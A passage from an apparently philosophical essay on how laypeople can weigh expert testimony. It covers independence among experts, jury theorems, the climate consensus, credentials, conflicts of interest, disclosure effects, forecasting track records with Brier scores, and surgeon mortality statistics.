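Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that the conclusion depends entirely on the second assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, take 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and suppose that both groups agree on 60 of the true ones. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so its extra agreements must all be on false claims. If it agrees on 30 false claims and the autonomous group on 10, the claims agreed on are true 67% of the time in the dependent group and 86% in the autonomous one. But suppose instead that both groups agree on 10 false claims,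 while the dependent group agrees on 80 true ones and the autonomous group on 60. Then the dependent group does better, with 89% against 86%. We can't tell from the idea of independence which supposition to make.

Wright still values autonomy because it helps groups reason. If Iris accepts a claim because Jill told her to, nobody hears the objection that only Iris knew enough to raise. Autonomy is therefore worth more when the experts differ, since ten identical experts deciding separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Wright would expect a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist predicting unemployment to agree on a wrong answer less often than three macroeconomists at the Federal Reserve. This is useful to a novice, because it is much easier to look up what experts trained in than to find out who influenced whom.

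### How many votes is a crowd worth?

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the members' answers are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

If people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, in a group of eleven 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

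That 98% is the probability before the votes are counted. Once the count is known, the probability that the majority is right depends on its margin. Each vote multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and opposing votes cancel, so a 51–50 split is worth one vote and gives a probability of 60%. A 61–40 split gives odds of about 5,000 to 1. Goldman was right to be wary of narrow majorities, even when the voters are independent.

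Real experts rarely are. Philosophers who argue about majorities have seldom estimated how much dependence costs, an omission that *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* tries to repair using jury theorems. Statisticians have a simple formula for a related problem. If $n$ people make estimates and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, then averaging their estimates reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

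$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, each expert counts as one independent expert, and when $\rho$ is 1, the whole group counts as one. For values in between, the effective number of experts cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however large the group is.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
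| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds almost nothing to the accuracy of their combined judgment. The correlation has to be measured between errors rather than answers, because good experts often agree simply by being right.

The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no opinions. It is fairly accurate for the two partly dependent toxicologists, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. That makes them worth 1.33 votes and gives a ratio of about 6.3, close to the true figure of 6. But the formula can be very inaccurate for larger groups. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the toxicologists are repeating one handbook, which is right 80% of the time, and a 50% chance that they worked independently. The correlation is again 0.5. If two toxicologists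 agree, the ratio is 6, but if ten all agree, it is only about 4.5. Ten independent people who are each right 80% of the time would seldom all agree, so their unanimity suggests that they used the handbook.

### The climate consensus

The best-known appeal to agreement among experts is the claim that 97% of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. The figure comes from several studies that counted different things. *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Doran and Zimmerman, 2009) surveyed earth scientists on whether human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. Among climate specialists who published mainly on climate, 75 of the 77 who answered said yes.

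In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), Cook and colleagues measured agreement by counting papers. Volunteers read 11,944 abstracts and found that about a third endorsed human-caused warming, fewer than 1% rejected it and two-thirds took no position. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97% endorsed it, mostly by implication. Critics objected to this figure because it leaves out the two-thirds, but taking no position is weak evidence of doubt, since scientists don't usually restate what their readers already accept. When Cook and colleagues asked scientists to rate their own papers, far fewer chose "no position", and 97% of the papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming.

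These studies show that climate scientists agree, but they were not designed to show whether the scientists reached their views independently, which is what the charge of groupthink disputes. A critic can accept the 97% figure and say that the scientists would have agreed even if they were wrong, because they train together and referee each other's papers. In Goldman's terms, they would be non-discriminating reflectors.

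A novice will find it hard to check whether experts reached their agreement independently. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of two doctors who reach the same diagnosis. The doctors may have had similar training, read the same test results or talked to each other. Any of these could produce the same agreement, but how much the patient should discount it depends on which one did. She would have to know what the doctors would have said if the test had been wrong, and she hears only their diagnosis.

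People's intuitions are not much help in judging how much agreement among experts should count. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople failed to notice that sources sharing the same evidence were partly redundant, although they seemed to do better when the sources shared a background. Experts can't just calculate the answer either, because the standard Bayesian methods fail even for a small network of people who all talk to each other.

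Climate scientists rely on much of the same work. Pilditch and colleagues mention that current climate models share components, so twenty models that agree are not twenty separate results. A novice should not count thousands of climatologists as thousands of independent votes, but she needs only a few. If each scientist were right only 80% of the time, three independent votes for a claim would raise her confidence in it from 50% to 98%.

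The charge of groupthink is therefore serious only if one shared mistake could have misled nearly everybody, as the handbook could. An error in a component that climate models share could mislead people who rely on the models, but it could not have affected nineteenth-century measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, or thermometer readings taken before anyone had built a model. Social pressure could in principle affect how scientists interpret all of this evidence, so it also helps to find people who agreed when nobody expected them to. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and re-examined them, partly with money from a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it. By Barnett's test, his agreement was worth more than that of a climatologist whose answer everyone could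 have guessed.

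## Credentials, endorsements and conflicts of interest

The juror cannot judge the two toxicologists' dissertations, but other toxicologists did, and a doctorate is evidence of those examiners' judgment. Goldman therefore treats degrees, licences and work experience as assessments by "meta-experts", people who evaluate the expertise of others.

In his account, certifiers pass a trainee who has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and who knows, or at least believes, what they take to be the field's basic facts. A credential is therefore partly a sign of agreement with the certifiers. If every toxicologist must accept a standard way of estimating doses to qualify, then two qualified toxicologists who accept it do not provide two independent pieces of evidence for it. Similarly, a diploma from a school of astrology can be good evidence that its holder has mastered what astrologers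 consider fundamental, whether or not astrology is sound.

Suppose an examining board passes 90 of every 100 competent candidates and 30 of every 100 incompetent ones. Competent candidates are then three times as likely to earn its certificate, which gives the certificate a likelihood ratio of 3 for competence. If the board passed anyone who paid the fee, the ratio would be 1. Guerrero gives reasons to expect some boards like this. Colleges earn more by graduating more students, nearly everyone in some professions is rated excellent, and industries have set up their own peer-reviewed journals. An expert may also use a real qualification in one subject to speak about another that novices can't tell apart from it.

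Even a strict board would not help the juror much. A doctorate distinguishes a toxicologist from a layperson, but both witnesses have one, so it doesn't help the juror choose between them. A doctorate is also evidence of competence rather than honesty. Professional bodies teach ethics, but Guerrero points out that they punish only the most flagrant violations.

Being quoted in the news is a looser endorsement. The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, describes a reporter alone on a Sunday shift who needs a comment on new dietary guidelines and calls someone already known for having opinions about them. The expert and the newspaper each gain authority from the other, which Time calls mutual legitimation. If reporters choose whoever other reporters chose last month, the tenth newspaper to quote a nutritionist is repeating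 the first one's choice and adds no independent evidence of expertise.

### Who certifies the certifiers?

A certificate is only as reliable as the judgment of the people who issue it, which the juror can't assess either. She could look up who accredits the university, but then she would need a reason to trust the accreditors. Anyone who relies on an organisation that evaluates AI systems faces the same regress.

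Goldman proposes tracing certificates back to a few experts whose track records novices can check directly, because anyone could see that their answers were right. If those experts train others, novices can reasonably infer that the trainees have similar knowledge and methods. If they vouch for people they did not train, that is also some evidence of expertise.

Longer chains of certification are weaker evidence of competence. If nine in ten of the people whom a competent teacher certifies are competent, and incompetent teachers produce only incompetent pupils, then about 73% of certificate holders are competent after three generations. Goldman adds that some experts are worse than others at teaching what they know, or less strict about whom they certify, so it helps to know something about the training programme. A profession can also have elaborate certification without any verified record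 at the end of the chain. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials and very doubtful expertise.

### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about novices than most. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can assess scientists, even without being able to assess the science. She was responding to the worry that voters in a democracy can't responsibly choose between policies that depend on science they can't assess.

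Anderson ranks people's expertise in eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a bachelor's degree in science, scientists from other fields, outsiders with a relevant skill such as statistics, and people with doctorates in the field. The top three levels are scientists who regularly publish in the field, then those whose findings other specialists build on, and finally the field's leaders. Testimony deserves more weight at each level, with the steepest increases near the top.

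She then gives signs for judging three other things:

- An expert may be dishonest if she has a conflict of interest, has faked or cherry-picked data, or keeps misrepresenting her opponents.
- She may be irresponsible if she avoids peer review, goes on repeating claims after others have refuted them, or promotes theories that the public knows to be baseless.
- Experts probably have a consensus if reviews of the literature, surveys of specialists and reports by scientific academies all point the same way. Until they do, laypeople should suspend judgment.

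Anderson's test for repeated claims is related to dialectical superiority. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the other person just repeats the claim. A novice can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. But Anderson acknowledges that the person who rejects evolution would have passed the test by falsely answering that two of the animals were reptiles.

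She tested her criteria on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple web search and prominent links from them. Most of what she needed was on Wikipedia. For example, anyone can follow the evidence about one petition against the consensus without knowing any physics. According to one article, the petition had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* had sampled 30 of those who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject and found one active researcher.

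Climate science is an unusually easy case because many people have already surveyed the experts. Nobody has surveyed toxicologists about the juror's solvent, and courts generally forbid jurors to search the web anyway. Anderson would tell the juror to suspend judgment, which in a civil trial means finding for the factory, since the worker has the burden of proof.

Anderson also admits that many Americans were not using the ability she credits them with. She describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs of supposed climate authors with strong academic credentials. The participants said whether each author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The share who agreed depended on what the author had concluded and on the participants' own values:

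| Participants' values | Author called climate risk high | Author called climate risk low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 23% | 86% |

Participants were judging the authors against their own opinions, which experts can sensibly do with each other but novices can't. Anderson blames partisan media, political segregation and the influence of people's values, and concludes that citizens have the capacity to judge experts well but lack the disposition.

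### Does it take an expert to use the criteria?

Levy thinks the capacity is missing too. He agrees that the criteria are good and that people use them, but he denies that they can help someone who really doesn't know whom to trust, or who already trusts the wrong people.

Levy observes that in long-running disputes, both sides have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to the campaign against climate science. Opponents of COVID vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Anderson can discount Seitz's credentials because her ladder of expertise applies to one field at a time, and he was a physicist who did not do climate research. But Levy doubts that novices can tell where a field ends. His example is William Happer, another physicist, who denies that humans are changing the climate.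 Climate science relies heavily on physics, so Happer's being a physicist doesn't settle whether he is an outsider.

A novice could check whether Happer has published climate research. Suppose she finds that dissenters rarely publish in the leading journals. Mainstream scientists say this is because the dissenters' work is poor, while the dissenters say the journals shut them out. To decide who is right, she would have to judge the work herself, which she was using the criteria to avoid.

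Levy compares a novice who rules on whether a field's journals are fair to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who judges questions in somebody else's field. Philosophers generally regard trespassers as unreliable, and the novice knows even less than a trespasser does. Levy thinks people use the criteria for evaluating experts only to extend trust they already have. People who trust universities will trust the professors universities appoint, and people who trust other institutions will trust the experts those institutions endorse. Both groups are checking credentials, so telling them to check more carefully won't make them agree.

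This is a strong objection to Anderson's demonstration, which starts from Wikipedia and goes on to academies and journals. A reader who distrusts all of these would learn nothing from it. But Levy goes too far when he says that applying each criterion takes deep knowledge of the science, since counting how many signers of a petition claim a relevant degree doesn't require any. He also suggests that people already use the criteria about as well as they can. That is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Kahan's participants, who rated strong credentials so differently once they knew the expert's conclusion.

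Levy concedes that extending trust has some value and that an occasional reminder to check an expert's funding can help. The value of extending trust depends on where the trust began, and some of it began with things novices could see for themselves.

### Fields that outsiders cannot test

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen says he can barely understand aeronautical engineers, but he trusts their discipline as a whole because planes rarely crash. He therefore gives weight to the discipline's licences and peer review. This extends Goldman's solution to the regress, since Nguyen doesn't need to know any particular engineer's record.

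Nguyen calls a field obvious if ordinary adults can recognise its successes, and subtle if they can't. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. A novice can trust the engineers because their reactors work, and can trust the physicists because the engineers do. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one a cognitive island, and his most likely examples are morality and art. Only someone with good moral judgment can recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to test moral conclusions in a way that outsiders could follow.

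Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless on an island, because the people who need it can't find it. Nguyen disagrees, since someone with fairly good moral judgment can use that judgment to find an adviser whose judgment is better. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse, even if he chooses carefully and sincerely, and each new adviser will confirm the mistakes that led to the choice. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Levy describes a similar problem, in which people who trust the wrong sources go on to trust more of them, but he thinks it also happens in climate science. Nguyen's distinction between islands and other fields suggests that the problem needn't be as bad there, as long as outsiders can test some of what the field produces.

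Toxicology is somewhere in between. Doctors rely on it to treat poisonings, and patients visibly recover, so the juror has reason to think that toxicologists as a group know something. But those recoveries give her little reason to trust their methods for deciding whether ten years of low exposure caused one man's disease, because nobody ever finds out whether those answers were right. A field can have a good record on some questions and almost no outside check on others, and its experts hold the same certificate for both.

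Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, doubts that checklists can solve the problem, because anyone can imitate the signs on them. He thinks credentials and similar signs work tolerably for choosing an accountant or a carpenter, but become less reliable as the stakes rise. He recommends getting to know experts in neighbouring fields and using their opinions to adjust one's trust. A pharmacist friend, for example, may know which toxicologists are cranks. The novice is still relying on trust, but starts with someone they have known for years. Watson accepts that people without such a friend may have to suspend judgment.

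### Who is paying

A novice can often find out who pays an expert more easily than whether she is competent. Goldman takes the common-sense view that if one expert has a clear reason to mislead and her rival has none, a novice with no other evidence should trust the rival. An interest can distort what an expert sincerely believes as well as give her a reason to lie.

Goldman's evidence is a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published analyses of new cancer drugs. He calls these research reports, but they were economic analyses of whether the drugs were worth their price. In this small sample, nine of the 24 analyses funded by nonprofit organisations (38%) reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with one of the 20 funded by drug companies (5%).

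Suppose the nonprofit analyses were all correct, and the companies had paid for analyses of a similar mix of drugs. Then 38 in every 100 drugs were poor value, and the companies' analysts criticised only 5 of them. If those analysts never criticised a drug that was good value, the absence of criticism from them has a likelihood ratio of 38/33, or about 1.15, in a drug's favour. That is very weak evidence, while criticism from them would be very strong evidence against the drug. But the companies may have paid only for analyses of drugs they already expected to do well, in which case their analysts may have been entirely accurate. We can't tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right.

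Comparisons of hired witnesses have the same weakness, because lawyers choose experts who already agree with them. Murrie and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk, and randomly assigned each expert to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence.

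Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. In the case with the largest effect, the gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an expert from the prosecution group would give that offender a higher score than an expert from the defence group would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were unbiased. The gaps were generally larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires judging things like remorse, than on a scale based mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. Every expert believed that one side or the other had hired them, so we can't tell from the experiment which group was further from a neutral score.

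These experts had credentials, used standard instruments, and had no long relationship with a client. The juror should therefore expect some bias from both toxicologists even if they are honest, in addition to any bias the lawyers introduced by choosing them. She should expect more bias where the method leaves more room for judgment, and she can ask how much room it leaves without knowing any chemistry.

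### When disclosure backfires

The usual remedy is to make experts disclose their interests so that listeners can discount what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants saw jars of coins only briefly and from a distance, estimated how much money was in them, and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers who had examined the jars closely sent the participants suggestions.

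Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about this incentive and about $24 if they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors than estimators who did not know, and their advisers earned more.

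Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects listeners to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate, and she may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. Listeners don't know how much to discount the advice. The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, so the effect may be smaller for a family doctor. Both explanations apply only if the adviser knows about the disclosure when she gives her advice, so a patient who looks up her surgeon's payments after getting the advice should be safer than one whose surgeon announces them first.

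### When every expert has a stake

Disclosure is even less useful when the listener already knows what it will contain. Guerrero uses the term "strategic expertise contexts" for situations in which one person knows much less than another and both know it, the gap comes from expertise, their interests don't fully coincide, and the mismatch gives the less informed person some reason for distrust. Most dealings with mechanics, dentists, lawyers and politicians meet these conditions. Guerrero thinks it may be unusual for a speaker to have no reason to mislead, as when a stranger gives directions, though philosophers of testimony have tended to start from such cases.

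His definition doesn't require every expert to have a stake, but he considers the cases in which one does the hardest. It doesn't help a driver to learn that her mechanic makes money from repairs, because a second mechanic would too. Counting minor interests also helps little, because nearly every expert wants to make money, gain prestige or be right. Levy makes a similar point about research funding. Climate sceptics accuse climatologists of depending on grants, and climatologists accuse sceptics of depending on oil companies. The tobacco industry paid for genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and Levy doubts that a novice could see why that money was corrupting and a government grant is not.

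Guerrero's better suggestions try to change the experts' situation instead of describing it. A lawyer who is paid only if she wins has a reason to be honest about a client's chances. Chinese airline officials responsible for preventing computer failures at the start of the year 2000 were in the air at midnight, so their own safety depended on their work. Such arrangements require a result that outsiders can observe, and they can go wrong if they reward the wrong one, as when bonuses tied to a share price tempt executives into fraud. Guerrero also proposes a public database of experts and their records, from which courts and journalists could draw names at random. That would stop a factory's lawyer from interviewing toxicologists until she found one whose opinion helped her case.

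Random selection would not help if the whole field shared a bias. Goldman considers a shared bias more serious than one expert's financial interest because it is harder for a novice to see. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, or a field may overlook certain evidence because it has excluded the people who would have noticed it. Suppose that practitioners would endorse their main method in 95 of 100 cases where it works and in 80 of 100 where it doesn't, and that they all give the same answer in each case. Their endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (95/80), however many of them a novice asks.

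A novice can spot one expert's private interest by comparing her with colleagues who don't share it. If the whole field shares it, the expert's rivals, her examiners and the referees of her papers will look as sound as she does. Someone in a neighbouring field may complain, but that field may want the same grants, and Goldman doubts that a novice could tell whether the complaint was fair. The novice would do better to look for predictions the field has made that the public could have seen fail.

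## Track records and how to score them

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice can't check most of an expert's past answers, but she can check those that events later settle, such as the forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe or a mechanic's claim that a new part will fix her engine. For repairs and cures, Goldman adds, the treated engine or patient should recover faster than similar untreated ones. This comparison matters more for doctors than for mechanics, because some illnesses, such as colds, go away without treatment.

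### What makes a record usable

An expert's prediction can be scored only if she makes it before anyone knows the outcome and states it precisely enough that it could turn out wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on context. Someone who said that war might break out can therefore claim to have been right whether or not it does. Even forecasters who made a clear prediction often say, when it fails, that the event nearly happened or still will.

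The novice also has to be able to see the outcome herself. If only other toxicologists can tell whether a toxicologist's past answers were right, she has to take their word for it, so she is weighing endorsements again.

The questions used to score an expert should be hard to answer correctly by guessing. Goldman observes that a doctor prescribing a drug chooses from tens of thousands of medicines, so she is unlikely to pick an effective one by luck. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had even more ways to go wrong.

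The questions in an expert's track record should also resemble the present one. Huang's *Track Records* describes a manufacturer who has succeeded with electric cars and now wants to develop electric helicopters. His success with cars is some evidence that he will succeed with helicopters, but it is hard to say how much.

Even a record that meets all these conditions will mislead a novice if the expert has faked it or shows her only the successes.

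### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if it rains. A novice can only check probabilities across many forecasts. One such check is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she said 30%.

The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

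$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability she gave on occasion $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. She also gets her best expected score by being honest. If she believes the chance of rain is 30%, her expected score for announcing $f$ is $0.3(1-f)^2 + 0.7f^2$, which is smallest when $f$ is 0.3.

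If it rains on 5 days in every 100 in a desert town, a man who predicts "no rain" every morning with complete certainty, without ever looking at the sky, will be right 95% of the time. His Brier score will be 0.05, which makes him look like a superb forecaster.

To see what is wrong, we can split the score into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

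The forecaster gave the probability $f_k$ on $n_k$ days, and it rained on a share $\bar{o}_k$ of those days. It rained on a share $\bar{o}$ of all days. Reliability, despite its name, measures how badly calibrated she is, so a low number is good. Resolution measures how well she separates days with a high chance of rain from days with a low one. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, which she can't control.

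Here are three forecasters in the desert town:

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| Always 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 50% on ten days, five of them wet, and 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.025 |

The man who always says "no rain" scores well only because rain is rare, and his resolution is zero. Someone who always says 5% is perfectly calibrated but just as useless to anyone planning a picnic. Only the third forecaster has any skill. But if she had to answer yes or no, and said "rain" on all ten of her doubtful days, she would be right on 95 days out of 100, as often as the man who never forecasts rain.

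A Brier score of 0.1 for rain forecasts would be very good in a city where it rains on half the days, but bad in a desert. A novice should therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or compare a forecaster's score with what a simple rule would have scored.

Real forecasters have had the desert problem too. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an experiment in which J. P. Finley forecast tornadoes in the central and eastern United States. In 1884 Finley reported that more than 95% of his forecasts had been correct, and critics responded within months. Tornadoes were so rare that he would have been right about 98% of the time if he had never forecast one. He still had some skill. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, rates his forecasts as a 36% improvement on chance.

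### How many questions it takes

Suppose a novice wants to know whether a forecaster answering yes-or-no questions has any skill or is just flipping a coin, which would be right half the time. If a skilled forecaster is right with probability $p$, each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of $p/0.5$, or $2p$, in favour of skill, and each wrong answer has a ratio of $2(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.6, those ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so the novice learns very little from one answer.

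Over many questions the ratios multiply, which means that their logarithms add up. If the forecaster really is skilled, the average amount added per question is

$$D = p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)$$

To reach odds of 20 to 1 from even odds, the novice needs a total of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. Dividing by $D$ gives the number of questions this takes on average:

| Forecaster is right | Average gain per question, $D$ | Questions needed |
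|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.0050 | about 600 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | about 150 |
| 70% | 0.0823 | about 36 |
| 80% | 0.193 | about 16 |
| 90% | 0.368 | about 8 |

Few human experts have publicly answered 150 comparable questions, although an AI system could do so in minutes. Because 150 is only an average, a forecaster who is right 60% of the time still has roughly an even chance of falling short of 20 to 1 after that many questions.

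The novice needs more questions if she starts out sceptical. If she thinks only one forecaster in a hundred is skilled, she needs a combined ratio of about 2,000 to reach odds of 20 to 1, which takes about 380 questions instead of 150. She also needs more if the questions are related. Ten correct forecasts about jobs, house prices and share prices may all have depended on predicting one recession.

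Open-ended questions are far more informative than yes-or-no questions. A correct yes-or-no answer can at most double the odds that a forecaster is skilled rather than guessing at random. But suppose a doctor picks one medicine out of 1,000, only one of them works, and a good doctor would find it half the time. A single success then multiplies the odds that the doctor is good rather than picking at random by 500. The moon landing in Goldman's example is convincing for the same reason, even though it is a single success.

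### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts who studied politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts typically answered a question by dividing ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength.

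The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave each outcome the same probability, whom Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, and much worse than statistical models. They were about as accurate outside their own fields as inside them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that forecasters with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than less prominent colleagues.

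How the experts thought made more difference to their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two kinds of thinker. "Hedgehogs" explained everything with one big idea and were very sure of themselves, while "foxes" combined many smaller ideas and doubted their conclusions. The foxes were more accurate. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe foxes as people who often say "however", where hedgehogs say "moreover". A novice can listen for these words, but she may not find an expert who often says "however" persuasive.

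The experts did far better than the Berkeley undergraduates who answered some of the same questions, so the study doesn't show that experts know nothing, though people often cite it for that. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the choice of answers narrow. This helped the chimpanzee, because its random guesses could not land on absurd forecasts, such as the economy growing by a million per cent. The experts were also anonymous and had little reason to try hard.

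The more useful finding for a novice is that credentials did little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones within this group, so she could tell them apart only by their records.

### Does a good record last?

A record helps a novice only if people who did well before tend to do well again. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament to find out which of five research programmes could produce the most accurate forecasts. A typical question, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers tried to choose questions for which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%, so that nobody could do well just by answering easy questions.

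The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Each year it took the top 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average the next year. Tetlock and colleagues report that, as a group, their scores didn't slip at all. About 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts, and the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters.

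Some of the superforecasters' success may have come from their new teammates or from being told they were super. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would need further experiments to separate these effects from skill.

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found a weaker pattern in a later IARPA tournament. They divided 188 questions into an earlier and a later half and scored 326 forecasters on each. Forecasters' scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. A forecaster who was well above average on the first 94 questions would probably be above average on the next 94, but by less than half as much.

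After only 20 questions, forecasters' past performance predicted their later accuracy better than tests of their intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did. But this measure of performance included how active they had been. Until about 40 questions had been settled, the number of forecasts someone had made predicted their later accuracy better than the accuracy of those forecasts did, probably because good forecasters keep revising their answers as news comes in. A novice who has only a short record to judge might look at how often the expert revises forecasts.

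Good forecasters don't win every tournament, either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes a later tournament in which one team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of a team of supposed top forecasters.

### Surgeons and their sickest patients

Since the early 1990s, New York State has published the death rates of individual heart surgeons' patients. Novices can understand this measure because anyone can tell whether a patient has died. But a surgeon's rate depends partly on the mixture of patients she treats, which statisticians call her case mix.

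Suppose two surgeons have each operated on 200 people:

| | Ordinary patients | Very sick patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 1 death in 100 (1%) | 10 deaths in 100 (10%) | 5.5% |
| Surgeon B | 3 deaths in 150 (2%) | 6 deaths in 50 (12%) | 4.5% |

Surgeon A is the better choice for both very sick patients and healthier ones, but her overall death rate is higher because she takes more of the very sick. She could cut it from 5.5% to 1% by refusing them all, without becoming any better at surgery. Some of the patients she refused might die without an operation, and no surgeon's death rate would include them.

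Surgeons appear to respond to this incentive. Pennsylvania published similar figures, and when Schneider and Epstein surveyed heart surgeons there in the 1990s, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

New York tries to correct for case mix by comparing the number of each surgeon's patients who die with the number expected for patients like hers. If an average surgeon would lose 2% of the ordinary patients and 12% of the very sick ones, we would expect 14 of A's patients to die and 9 of B's. A lost 11 and B lost 9, so A now looks better than average and B looks average. However, the correction accounts only for the risks that hospitals record. A surgeon who notices that a patient is frailer than his chart suggests can still improve her figures by refusing to operate on him.

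Deaths are also rare enough that chance matters a great deal. By the same calculation as before, even if two surgeons have identical patients, telling one with a 4% death rate from one with a 2% rate takes about 380 operations on average, which can be several years of work.

Forecasters have a case mix too, because in most tournaments they choose which questions to answer and when. A forecast made a week before an election is easier than one made six months before. Himmelstein and colleagues compared a simple score, which adjusted for the difficulty of each question, with one that also adjusted for timing and for how well each question distinguished good forecasters from bad ones. Predictions based on the simple score correlated with accuracy on later questions at 0.28, and those based on the fuller score at 0.41. A novice who sees only a percentage of correct answers can't make these adjustments,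 so she may prefer the wrong expert. Huang notes that a top scientist who works only on extremely hard problems may have a worse record than her colleagues.

### When everyone follows the leader

Huang argues that track records can fail even if they are complete, accurate and open to everyone. In her computer model, scientists try to estimate how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates her estimate with some random error and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see everyone else's average score.

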